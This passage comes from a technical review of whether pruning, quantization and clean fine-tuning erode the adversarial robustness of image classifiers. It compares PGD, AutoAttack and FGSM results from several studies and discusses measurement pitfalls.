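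| Training and fine-tuning | Change in robust accuracy, ordinary PGD | Change, corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | Fell by more than 25 points | Fell by less than 1 point |
| With weight decay | Rose by 3.5 points | Rose by less than 0.4 points |

Ordinary PGD would have led to opposite conclusions about pruning depending on whether training used weight decay, a routine setting. Without weight decay, the unpruned network's large outputs hid its gradients, so it looked robust when it was not. Pruning reduced this effect and so seemed to remove robustness that the network never had. With weight decay, the 90 or so extra epochs of fine-tuning acted like stronger weight decay, so the attack needed more steps to succeed and pruning would have seemed to improve robustness.

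The same corrections also weaken the broader argument about capacity. In Lee and Chandrakasan's comparison of standard models, one 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 points more robust under PGD, but only 0.41 points more robust under the corrected attack. For standard models, an uncorrected attack can therefore make either adding or removing capacity appear to improve robustness.

The 3.68-point gain that Jordao and Pedrini found for ResNet56 is well within the range of such errors, as is VGG16's 2.21-point loss. Nobody seems to have repeated their measurements with corrected attacks, so some of the gain could still be real. But ResNet56's starting score of 21.60% under FGSM is weak evidence of its robustness, because the unregularized WideResNet scored about the same at half the attack limit and fell to almost zero under PGD.

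The corrected results are also limited, because accuracy under attack won't show a modest difference in robustness between the two networks if the attack succeeds on nearly every image both before and after pruning. It would be more informative to use a smaller limit on how much the attack can change each image, or to measure the average size of the smallest change that fools each network.

### Recent tests

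Newer studies have not settled the question. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested standard models with AutoAttack both before and after pruning and standard fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues used AutoAttack on sparse networks, but they trained those networks adversarially.

In the closest recent test, *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) pruned half the weights of two small networks that read imagined movements from the brain's electrical signals, then fine-tuned them. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD from five random starts, after a pilot experiment in which 10, 20 and 50 steps gave the same accuracy. Accuracy under attack went from 22.83% to 23.60% for one network and from 42.39% to 42.12% for the other, and clean accuracy also barely changed. These results match the corrected measurements of Lee and Chandrakasan, in which pruning and fine-tuning a standard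 model made almost no difference.

Rehman and Shafique did find that attacks transferred less well between the original and pruned networks. This may explain why Jordao and Pedrini's pruned ResNet56 kept 32.73% accuracy under attacks made for the unpruned network, but only 25.28% under attacks made for the pruned network itself. Pruning can therefore help against an attacker who has only the original network, but that protection disappears if the attacker obtains the pruned one.

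Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, report much larger gains. They left the weights of a ResNet-50 unchanged and trained only the choice of which weights to keep, using clean images in several visual styles and favouring weights on which the styles agreed. On PACS, a set that includes photographs and cartoons, the network at 80% sparsity did far better under small attacks:

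| Attack limit, ten-step PGD | Unpruned, familiar styles | 80% sparse, familiar styles | Unpruned, new style | 80% sparse, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.52% | 69.32% | 24.38% | 46.24% |
| 4/255 | 15.67% | 40.67% | 11.69% | 21.85% |
| 8/255 | 5.66% | 12.41% | 4.44% | 4.06% |

The gain at 2/255 was larger under PGD than under FGSM, so it can't be explained by the use of a one-step attack. Output scale could still explain it, because Sazdar and colleagues report neither a correction for scale nor a gradient-free attack. If the gain is real, it supports the idea that removing the right weights makes a network less sensitive, at least to small changes. It does not show that fine-tuning helps, because the remaining weights never changed. On familiar styles, some advantage remained at the usual limit of 8/255, but both networks failed on most images.

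### Evidence that does not depend on a strong attack

Some of the evidence for pruning avoids these measurement problems. Tests that add a blank square or blur to an image use no gradients, so a network's output scale cannot make it look more robust than it is. In Jordao and Pedrini's main comparison, every pruned and fine-tuned network handled the blank square better than its unpruned version, although results for blur and contrast were mixed. But when they used either of two other scoring methods to choose which ResNet56 filters to prune, the pruned network handled the square slightly worse than the unpruned one. These image changes are fixed in advance, however, so a network that handles them may still fail against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

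A mathematical guarantee also avoids the problem, because it holds for every attack within the limit. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, measured robustness also rose at first, with or without adversarial training. For a simulated one-legged robot, it improved up to about 40% pruning. For a two-legged walker, it rose, then collapsed beyond 50%. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern. However, the guarantee covers only pruning, not later fine-tuning.

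Guo and colleagues' results with the Carlini–Wagner attack also deserve more weight than those with FGSM, because Carlini–Wagner takes many steps rather than one. They suggest that moderate pruning with retraining can move a standard model's decision boundary slightly further from the images. This is compatible with near-zero accuracy at 8/255, since the boundary can move and still be within 8/255 of nearly every image.

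None of these image studies fine-tuned a pruned robust model on clean images. Their slight robustness gains in standard models are therefore consistent with the finding by Thorsteinsson and colleagues that a pruned robust model lost nearly all its robustness during standard fine-tuning.

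## Does removing weights or fine-tuning do the damage?

If the ordinary loss causes the damage, standard fine-tuning should weaken even an unpruned robust network, and pruning alone should do little harm. If the pruned structure causes it, the harm should grow with sparsity whichever loss the fine-tuning uses. Sehwag and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to distinguishing between these explanations. They pruned robust networks, then either left them unchanged or fine-tuned them on clean or adversarial images.

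### Pruned networks with three kinds of treatment

The main networks were VGG16 and a Wide-ResNet, both adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues removed the smallest weights, or the filters with the smallest total weight, in 40 steps. Each step ended with five epochs of fine-tuning at a low learning rate. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

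VGG16 started at 81.6% clean and 43.3% robust accuracy. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Pruning | Sparsity | No fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 50% | 78.1% / 40.0% | 84.9% / 31.8% | 80.9% / 41.4% |
| Unstructured | 75% | 63.2% / 28.4% | 85.9% / 32.9% | 80.2% / 40.8% |
| Unstructured | 90% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 86.1% / 22.9% | 78.4% / 39.8% |
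| Structured | 50% | 39.5% / 19.0% | 86.5% / 29.3% | 80.5% / 45.3% |
| Structured | 75% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 87.9% / 2.8% | 78.5% / 47.6% |
| Structured | 90% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 86.4% / 0.0% | 69.0% / 41.6% |

The first row supports the loss explanation. Removing half the weights lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points. Standard fine-tuning then lowered it by another 8.2 points, while clean accuracy rose above its level before pruning.

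Pruning alone reduced robust accuracy slightly more than clean accuracy. VGG16 lost 5% of its robust accuracy at 49% unstructured or 28% structured sparsity. Its clean accuracy fell by the same proportion at 59% unstructured or 34% structured sparsity.

The last row shows that a very small network can still be robust. At 90% structured sparsity, adversarial fine-tuning gave 41.6% robust accuracy and standard fine-tuning gave none. The two networks are the same size but may not contain the same filters, because each pruning step acts on the network produced by the previous round of fine-tuning.

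### Why fine-tuning seems to help at 75% sparsity

At 75% unstructured sparsity, the order reverses, and robust accuracy is higher with fine-tuning (32.9%) than without it (28.4%). The main reason is that without fine-tuning the pruned network classifies only 63.2% of clean images correctly, and an image misclassified even without an attack cannot count as robust. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by almost 23 points, so many more images could count as robust.

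Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy removes most of this effect. The ratio is roughly the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The table leaves out networks at or near chance level because the ratio isn't meaningful for them.

| Network and pruning | Before pruning | Pruned only | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
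| VGG16, unstructured 50% | 53% | 51% | 37% | 51% |
| VGG16, unstructured 75% | 53% | 45% | 38% | 51% |
| VGG16, structured 50% | 53% | 48% | 34% | 56% |
| Wide-ResNet, unstructured 50% | 50% | 41% | 42% | 48% |
| Wide-ResNet, unstructured 75% | 50% | 29% | 33% | 47% |

In VGG16, standard fine-tuning lowered the share in all three cases, including the two where robust accuracy rose. In the Wide-ResNet, however, pruning did most of the damage, and standard fine-tuning repaired a little of it. Adversarial fine-tuning repaired nearly all of it, so the smaller network still had the capacity for robustness that fine-tuning with the ordinary loss did not restore.

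These shares may overstate robustness in two ways. A damaged network may get only the easy images right, and easy images are probably harder to attack, which would make the networks without fine-tuning look more robust than they are. Ten-step PGD may also make the networks with standard fine-tuning look too robust, if their outputs grew large enough to disrupt the attack. This could explain the Wide-ResNet's small gains.

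### Fine-tuning without pruning

The most direct test of the loss explanation is to fine-tune a robust network without pruning it. Sehwag and colleagues did this with a smaller network trained for verified robustness. A verification method calculates limits on the network's outputs for all changes to an image within the attack radius, here only 2/255. It counts the image only if those limits guarantee that the correct class scores highest for every such change. Verified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under PGD is an upper bound.

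Five epochs of standard fine-tuning cut verified accuracy from 51% to 6.5%. Together with the results for pruning the same network, this allows a comparison of each treatment alone and both together:

| Verified accuracy | No fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 51.0% | 6.5% |
| 50% of weights removed | 49.5% | 6.5% |

Pruning alone lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points, and fine-tuning alone lowered it by 44.5. Doing both also lowered it by 44.5 points, although the exact match may be a coincidence. Removing half the weights from a second network, built only from convolutional layers, changed its robust accuracy from 42.3% to 42.5%, and standard fine-tuning then reduced it to 1.4%.

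A fall in verified accuracy can mean that attacks now succeed, or only that the verifier can no longer prove that they fail. The second is a serious possibility here, because an adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 69.3% accuracy under attack but a verified accuracy of 0.0%. When Sehwag and colleagues pruned the verified network and fine-tuned it on PGD-attacked images, its verified accuracy also dropped sharply, while its accuracy under attack held up. For the control without pruning, we have only verified accuracy, so we can't tell how much real robustness those five epochs of fine-tuning destroyed.

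In tests with adversarial attacks, unpruned networks lost much less robustness from fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained all layers of a robust ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.56%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 53.63% to 52.66%. Their method includes a step that moves the weights partway back toward the robust ones. If they applied it here, fine-tuning alone reduced accuracy under attack by more than these figures show.

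Shafahi and colleagues trained for longer in their same-task experiment, updating all layers for about 26 epochs. Their robust CIFAR-10 network lost half a point, and their CIFAR-100 network fell from 22.76% to 21.83%. Both runs very lightly penalized changes to the features, and both kept the batch-normalization parameters fixed, which may have protected the networks.

So standard fine-tuning can leave an unpruned network's robustness almost intact, at least when the fine-tuning is gentle. This fits the pruning results if, as in the toy model, fine-tuning does more harm when there is more error to correct. The next section covers a further check on this idea, the full-precision control in Thorsteinsson and colleagues' quantization experiments.

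### Do the two losses pull in opposite directions?

Sehwag and colleagues also asked why clean training would hurt robustness. For every weight in the verified network before pruning, they computed one gradient from the ordinary loss and another from the loss used in verified training. On average, the two gradients had opposite signs for 52% of the weights, which the researchers took as evidence that the objectives conflict.

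But two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs for about 50% of the weights. To see how little 52% adds, suppose that the pairs of gradient values follow a two-dimensional bell curve centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$. The share $p$ with opposite signs is then

$$p = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = \cos(0.52\,\pi) \approx -0.06 .$$

A correlation of −1 would mean complete opposition, and 0 would mean no relation. In the toy model of strong and weak features, the gradients for all hundred weak features change sign under attack once their weights are slightly positive. The measured network shows no comparable reversal. With so many weights, the extra two points are probably not pure chance, but the effect is small.

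Unrelated directions can still be harmful. Suppose clean training moves the weights a distance $s$ along its own downhill direction. The robust loss then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{robust}} \approx -\rho\,\|g\|\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,s^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the robust loss and $h$ is its curvature along the path. With $\rho = -0.06$, the first term raises the robust loss by only 6% of what an equally long step in the best direction would take off it. The second term does not depend on $\rho$ at all. A fully trained robust network sits near a low point of its own loss, where $g$ is small and most paths lead upward, so a long enough move in an unrelated direction can do great damage.

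The amount of damage depends on which weights change. When Zhu and colleagues tested single layers, the most harmful change lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points when made to the least sensitive layer and by 53.03 points, nearly to zero, when made to another. Ordinary training does not optimize for the most harmful change, which may be why ten epochs of it reduced robust accuracy so little.

The sign count therefore fits the drift version of the loss explanation better than the preference version, but it is weak evidence. It counts tiny and large gradients equally, so strong opposition in a few important weights would barely change it. It also comes from an unpruned network before fine-tuning, which had less error to correct than a heavily pruned network would.

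Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, took the size of the gradients into account. They studied networks that train on both losses at once, and measured conflict as

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\big),$$

where $g_c$ and $g_a$ are the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses. At an attack radius of zero the losses are identical and $\mu$ is zero. They prove that an upper limit on $\mu$ grows with the square of the radius. In a simple classifier that told handwritten ones from twos, where they could compute the worst attack exactly, $\mu$ itself grew almost that fast.

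$\mu$ rises when gradients get longer as well as when they diverge, so a larger $\mu$ does not have to mean stronger opposition. Two perpendicular gradients of length 2 give $\mu = 4$, while two opposite gradients of length 1 give $\mu = 2$. The growth that Xue and colleagues found is therefore compatible with losses that are unrelated rather than opposed. That growth does suggest that the 52% might have been higher at 8/255, since Sehwag and colleagues used a quarter of that radius.

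### Sparsity or training time?

Sehwag and colleagues argue that robustness declines at high sparsity because heavily pruned networks have been fine-tuned for many clean epochs, while lightly pruned networks have been through few and keep their robustness. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause because each extra round of pruning added five clean epochs, so sparsity and training time rose together.

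Training time alone doesn't explain some of Sehwag and colleagues' results. From 50% to 75% unstructured sparsity, VGG16 had more clean training, yet its robust accuracy rose by a point. At 90% sparsity, removing single weights left 22.9% robust accuracy and removing filters left none, though the schedule was apparently the same. What the pruning removed must matter too. Removing filters does more immediate damage, so fine-tuning on the ordinary loss has more to rebuild. The few surviving filters may also amplify an attack, as the structural explanation holds. Sehwag and colleagues didn't measure operator norms, so the results can't separate these possibilities.

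In a later experiment, training time no longer varied with sparsity. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, started from a larger robust Wide-ResNet with 88.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.61% under AutoAttack. They removed individual weights during 50 epochs of training and then fine-tuned for another 100, using only clean images in both stages.

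They compared two ways to train the pruned network. One used the ordinary loss on the correct labels. The other trained it to match soft labels, which are the probabilities that the original robust network gave to each class.

| Sparsity | Ordinary loss, clean / AutoAttack | Soft labels, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 93.59% / 0.00% | 88.69% / 48.26% |
| 87.5% | 93.27% / 0.00% | 88.40% / 44.87% |
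| 93.75% | 92.87% / 0.00% | 88.30% / 42.01% |

Robustness disappeared at every sparsity with the ordinary loss, but most of it remained with soft labels, even though both versions of a network had lost the same share of weights and trained on the same clean images. The choice of target accounts for 48 points at 75% sparsity, while removing the weights accounts for at most about four.

This confirms that the fine-tuning loss matters, but it corrects Sehwag and colleagues' explanation that the damage comes from the absence of attacked images. Jian and colleagues' soft-label networks were also fine-tuned without attacked images. Clean images are enough to keep most of a network's robustness if the training target preserves how the robust network behaves on them.

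Results under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, also cast doubt on the robustness that seemed to survive in Sehwag and colleagues' networks. At 75% sparsity, the network trained on the ordinary loss still had 48.47% accuracy under FGSM and 2.47% under ten-step PGD, but 0% under AutoAttack. VGG16's 22.9% accuracy at 90% sparsity was measured under ten-step PGD and might not hold under AutoAttack.

Jian and colleagues then mixed the two targets, which bears on whether drift or preference is the better explanation. They pruned a robust CIFAR-100 network to 75% sparsity using soft labels and a penalty on how strongly each layer's output depends on the input image, and gradually added the ordinary loss. The soft-label term had a weight of 1,000 throughout.

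| Weight on ordinary loss | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.92% | 36.70% | 33.08% | 26.44% |
| 0.01 | 61.74% | 36.87% | 32.15% | 25.31% |
| 0.1 | 65.03% | 36.03% | 28.98% | 22.52% |
| 1 | 78.66% | 40.64% | 5.95% | 0.08% |

Each time the ordinary loss made up more of the training objective, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. The preference explanation predicts this trade-off. Random drift would not produce it so consistently, especially with the soft labels keeping the network close to its original behaviour. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed the collapse in robustness, because accuracy under that attack rose in the last row.

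The gradient signs and this experiment suggest different answers, but the signs come from an intact network at the start of clean training, while the mixed-target experiment measured a pruned network after 150 epochs. A weak initial tendency could grow as the network learns fragile features that reduce the error caused by pruning. Repeating the sign count during fine-tuning would test this. Li and colleagues measured robustness every 50 steps early in fine-tuning, which shows that such frequent measurement is practical.

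Given these results, the structural explanation accounts for less of the lost robustness, at least when pruning removes individual weights. Even with soft labels, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.61% to 42.01% as sparsity rose to 93.75%, while clean accuracy held steady. The ordinary loss did not contribute to this decline, so it could come from more sensitive layers or a shortage of capacity. Structural effects could account for a larger share of the lost robustness in structured pruning. Barsbey and colleagues found that robustness still declined faster than clean accuracy when half of the fine-tuning images were adversarial, but Sehwag and colleagues' VGG16 kept 41.6% robust accuracy at 90% structured sparsity when all of them were.

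## Why quantized models often keep the robustness that pruned models lose

Engineers rarely need to fine-tune a network after 8-bit quantization, but a heavily pruned network is barely usable until they do. If standard fine-tuning causes most of the lost robustness, this difference could explain why quantized models tend to stay robust. If so, fine-tuning a quantized robust model on clean images should make it as fragile as a pruned one. Two groups have run this experiment.

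### How far rounding moves the weights

If the rounding errors for a grid with step size $s$ fall evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, their average square is

$$\frac{1}{s}\int_{-s/2}^{s/2} e^2\, de = \frac{s^2}{12}.$$

If weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the quantization grid covers four standard deviations on either side of zero, the step with 8 bits is $8/255 \approx 0.031$ and the average squared error is 0.000082. The average squared weight is 1, so this error is about 0.008% of the squared weight norm. With 4 bits, the step is $8/15$ and the error is about 2.4%. Clipping adds almost no error because only about one weight in 16,000 lies outside the range. By comparison, pruning the smallest 80% of the same weights removes about 35% of the squared norm.

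*Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods at equal storage. Starting from 16-bit weights, rounding to 4 bits and pruning 75% of the weights both save three quarters of the memory, ignoring the storage needed to record which weights remain. The paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1 decibels for rounding, using the grid range that minimizes the squared error, and 5.6 decibels for pruning. The squared error is therefore about 1.2% of the weights' squared norm for rounding and 28% for pruning.

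Pruning removes terms from a unit's sum, whereas rounding pushes some weights up and others down, which adds a little noise. Under the idealized assumptions behind the earlier pruning calculation, rounding the weights of ten layers to 8 bits raises the variance of the activations by less than 0.1%, while pruning ten layers to 80% sparsity reduces it to about 1.3% of its original value. The stored batch-normalization statistics therefore stay accurate after 8-bit rounding, and fine-tuning has no signal collapse to repair. This fits the finding by Nagel and colleagues that 8-bit post-training quantization came within 1% of full-precision accuracy on every network they tested.

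Small weight errors should also leave the response to an attack nearly unchanged. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, split the total change in a layer's output into three terms. With $W$ for the weights, $E$ for the rounding error, $x$ for the input and $\delta$ for the attacker's change,

$$(W+E)(x+\delta) - Wx = W\delta + Ex + E\delta .$$

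The term $W\delta$ is the original layer's response to the attack, and $Ex$ is an error that also occurs on clean images. Only $E\delta$ changes how strongly the layer responds to the attack. For large random Gaussian matrices, the operator norm (the most a matrix can stretch an input) grows in proportion to the typical size of the entries, so the norm of $E$ is about $\sqrt{0.000082} \approx 0.9\%$ of the norm of $W$ at 8 bits and about 15% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits therefore changes the layer's operator norm by at most about 0.9%.

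Outliers can undo this advantage. Suppose a single weight lies 20 standard deviations from zero and the grid must include it. At 8 bits, the error is only about 0.2%. At 4 bits, the step grows to 2.67 standard deviations, and about 82% of the weights round to zero, as if they had been pruned. A narrower range would avoid this by clipping the outlier. Kuzmin and colleagues compared quantization and pruning on the weights of 46 pretrained models from the PyTorch library and three language models. Quantization usually had the smaller error at moderate compression, while pruning became more competitive at very low bit widths in layers with many outliers.

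### The same robust network, pruned and quantized

Thorsteinsson and colleagues compressed a robust ResNet-18 by pruning and by quantization, then tried each kind of fine-tuning. Before compression, the network had 85.72% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.22% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Compression | No fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
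|---|---|---|---|
| Filter pruning | 74.95% / 35.31% | 89.31% / 3.26% | 83.18% / 57.13% |
| 8-bit PTQ | 85.64% / 58.08% | 90.75% / 3.98% | 84.31% / 57.23% |

Quantization alone did not measurably change the network's robust accuracy, since the small rise is within the variation between runs. Pruning alone lowered it by 22 points. After standard fine-tuning, both networks had robust accuracy below 4%. Rounding did not protect the quantized network's robustness during this clean training, which lowered its robust accuracy by 54 points and raised its clean accuracy by 5.

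In the first column, the quantized network is already about as accurate as the original, so it can be used without fine-tuning. The pruned network has lost 11 points of clean accuracy, which is a good reason to fine-tune it, as in the second column.

A small robust network showed a similar pattern on Fashion-MNIST. Its robust accuracy was 82.80% after 8-bit PTQ, 82.65% after adversarial fine-tuning, and 25.66% after standard fine-tuning, although the last figure varied widely across three runs (standard deviation 10.61 points).

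On CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning took about 14 minutes for an uncompressed model and about 10 for a compressed one, compared with about 118 minutes for full adversarial training.

The comparison between pruning and quantization is less exact than it looks in the table. Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models at a learning rate of 0.1. For the quantized models they used 0.01 with momentum of 0.9, which adds a decaying share of earlier updates to each new one. Under a steady gradient, this momentum makes steps ten times as long, so the two settings may be closer than they look. Even so, the gap between 3.26% and 3.98% means little. The degree of pruning is also unclear. In the main text they settle on 80% sparsity, which gave clean accuracy similar to that of 8-bit quantization on Fashion-MNIST, but an appendix lists 50% for the ResNet-18.

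One figure is probably a copying error. For a quantized standard model after adversarial fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST, the main table gives 84.93% for both clean and robust accuracy, which would mean no attack succeeded. The appendix gives the robust accuracy as 79.43%. None of these problems could explain a drop from 58% to 4%.

### Larger networks without earlier robust training

The larger experiments used a Wide ResNet and a vision transformer on six datasets, but they compressed only standard models, so they show what fine-tuning does when there is hardly any robustness to lose. Thorsteinsson and colleagues attacked these networks with the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack, leaving out its gradient-free attack. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for the two hardest datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

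| Data and network | Uncompressed | 8-bit, standard fine-tuning | 80% pruned, standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 40.99% / 0.09% | 34.65% / 0.73% | 29.82% / 1.25% |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 36.95% / 0.50% | 32.63% / 0.24% | 26.72% / 0.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet | 31.82% / 0.07% | 26.47% / 0.07% | 26.86% / 2.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, transformer | 32.93% / 0.01% | 28.46% / 0.07% | 26.25% / 3.99% |

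Robust accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and here the pruned networks did better than the quantized ones. On CIFAR-10, the quantized Wide ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 0.63% to 3.33%. These gains give the opposing view some support under a stronger attack than FGSM, but they are small, and every pruned network in the table also lost clean accuracy. All of these networks still misclassified at least 96% of images under attack.

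The clean accuracies also raise a question about the runs, because they differ between the main table and the appendix, which is meant to be the complete version of that table. The uncompressed Wide ResNet has 68.63% on CIFAR-10 in the appendix and 86.48% in the main table. For the pruned transformer on Tiny ImageNet, the two tables give 26.25% and 64.86%. The small rises may therefore depend on which set of runs is correct.

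The results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, look better but come from a weak test. An uncompressed standard Wide ResNet kept 51.03% accuracy under attack because the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) uses limits of 0.1 and 0.3 for the same digits.

### Fine-tuning with no compression at all

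In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) reported what clean fine-tuning does to an uncompressed robust network, which Thorsteinsson and colleagues did not. They started from a robust ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and either applied PTQ or fine-tuned it for 60 epochs with QAT. They also ran the same fine-tuning at full precision. They measured robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

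| Treatment of the robust network | 4-bit | 8-bit | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (PTQ where quantized) | 76.16% / 47.84% | 76.95% / 46.58% | 77.06% / 46.43% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 88.95% / 0.10% | 90.48% / 0.03% | 90.93% / 0.00% |
| Fine-tuning on attacked images | 76.18% / 48.48% | 77.41% / 47.36% | 77.46% / 46.34% |

The last column isolates the effect of fine-tuning. In the middle row, the 8-bit and full-precision networks had the same starting weights, clean images and number of epochs, but only the 8-bit network had its numbers rounded. The full-precision network should have kept more robustness if rounding caused part of the loss, but it kept none. In the first row, rounding to 8 bits without fine-tuning did not reduce robustness. Clean fine-tuning alone is therefore enough to cause the entire loss in this network.

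The bottom row shows that long retraining need not destroy the robustness, since updating the weights for just as long on attacked images preserved it.

This control also changes how to read the earlier results for unpruned networks, where Shafahi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found small losses of robustness. Those results suggested that fine-tuning might do serious harm only when pruning had left extra error to correct. The ResNet20 had no extra error from pruning and still lost all its robustness. But even without pruning, a robust network makes errors that clean training can remove. This one started at 77% clean accuracy, while an ordinarily trained ResNet20 reaches about 92%.

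How much of that gap fine-tuning closed may matter more than where the error came from. The networks in Shafahi et al. and Zhu et al. gained about one and two points of clean accuracy, while the ResNet20 gained 14. The earlier experiments may also have limited how far the networks could change. The gain in clean accuracy doesn't precisely predict the loss of robustness, though, since the quantized ResNet-18 in Thorsteinsson et al. gained only five points and lost almost as much robustness as the ResNet20.

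Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the quantized network without attacked images, by training it to imitate a robust full-precision network. Starting from robust weights, the 8-bit network reached 76.72% clean and 48.16% robust accuracy. With only 1% of the training data, it reached 77.85% and 45.65%. When it started from standard weights, robust accuracy was only 18.52%, so imitation preserved existing robustness much better than it created new robustness. Jian and colleagues found that training on soft labels similarly helped pruned networks keep their robustness.

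### PTQ against QAT

Post-training quantization (PTQ) and quantization-aware training (QAT) can affect robustness very differently, though researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable when they write about "quantized models". In Li and colleagues' results for a robust starting model, robustness differs by more than 46 points between the two methods at 8 bits, because QAT normally includes standard fine-tuning. QAT therefore carries the same risk as fine-tuning after pruning, even when the rounding itself is harmless.

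Li and colleagues argue that such differences in procedure explain why earlier studies disagreed about quantization. The studies differed in whether they began with robust, standard or random weights, whether they trained on attacked images, and how large an attack they used. In Li and colleagues' own networks, trained from scratch on clean images, fewer bits helped against a very weak attack. At a limit of 1/255, rounding the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD by 33.47 points, and rounding only the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.31. At 8/255, the networks had almost no robustness at any bit width.

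QAT with adversarial images avoids the loss of robustness, but at 8 bits it had no clear advantage over PTQ followed by adversarial fine-tuning. Thorsteinsson and colleagues measured 55.38% robust accuracy for a robust ResNet-18 with QAT and 57.23% with PTQ and fine-tuning. At 4 bits, QAT better preserved the ResNet-18's accuracy and robustness, but it failed on their smaller Fashion-MNIST network. Li and colleagues found that adversarial QAT takes about seven times as long as ordinary training because each update requires a seven-step attack.

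The choice therefore depends partly on the bit width. At 8 bits, a robust network rarely needs QAT. At 2 bits, PTQ failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, and so did QAT that started from a trained network, whether standard or robust. Quantizing to so few bits poses much the same problem as heavy pruning, since the compressed network has to learn again.

### When rounding itself does damage

Very coarse rounding can ruin a robust network without fine-tuning. Song and colleagues rounded the weights of a robust Wide ResNet to 3 bits on an evenly spaced grid. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.3% to 19.8%, and accuracy under PGD attack fell from 46.8% to 17.7%. Clean accuracy fell so far that this is a general breakdown rather than a selective loss of robustness.

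A better grid prevented most of the damage. Song and colleagues spaced the grid points logarithmically, closer together near zero, and gave each layer between 2 and 4 bits according to how much rounding changed its operator norm. The network then had 81.8% clean accuracy and 48.6% accuracy under PGD, the latter slightly above the original network's. That gain is doubtful, because accuracy under PGD attacks made without access to the network's weights fell from 80.6% to 75.7%. This drop is close to the drop in clean accuracy, so the network probably kept about the same share of its robustness as of its clean accuracy.

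Their experiments also suggest that robust networks tolerate coarse rounding less well than standard ones. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy fell faster than the standard network's as the number of bits decreased. Robustly trained networks may therefore need more bits for post-training quantization to be safe.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, describe another way rounding can help an attacker. Quantized networks usually round their activations as well as their weights. This doesn't reliably erase an attacker's small changes, because the changes grow as they pass through the layers until they are large enough to push activations across the boundary to a different grid point. Lin and colleagues call this growth error amplification.

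A short calculation shows when rounding makes it worse. Suppose an attack has shifted an activation by $d$, the grid has step size $s$, and the activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between grid points. With $f$ for the fractional part of $d/s$, the average squared shift after rounding is

$$d^2 + s^2 f(1-f).$$

Rounding with a step of 0.1 erases a shift of 0.02 in four cases out of five and enlarges it to 0.1 in the fifth, so the average squared shift becomes five times as large. If the 0.1 step belongs to a 4-bit grid, an 8-bit grid over the same range has steps 17 times smaller and increases the average squared shift by only about 2%. Error amplification by rounding is therefore mainly a problem at low bit widths.

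Lin and colleagues measured the effect of attacks after the first layer of a network with 3-bit activations. They found that rounding reduced the effect of attacks up to about 3/255 and increased the effect of stronger ones. The formula never predicts a reduction. The measurements may differ from it because many activations lie close to zero, well away from the nearest rounding boundary.

They then attacked a standard Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255:

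| Activation precision | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% |

At 5 bits, accuracy under attack dropped by nine points while clean accuracy barely changed, so clean accuracy can hide damage from rounding as well as from fine-tuning. But this network had no robust training, and its 39.3% accuracy under a one-step attack is probably a poor measure of its true robustness. The experiment also stopped at 5 bits, so it does not contradict the 8-bit results for robust models.

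Lin and colleagues reduced the amplification with a training penalty that pushes each layer's singular values toward 1. With the strongest penalty, the 5-bit network reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 51.8% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 95.9% and 49.1% for the full-precision network with the same penalty. This result fits the structural explanation, but it also needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack.

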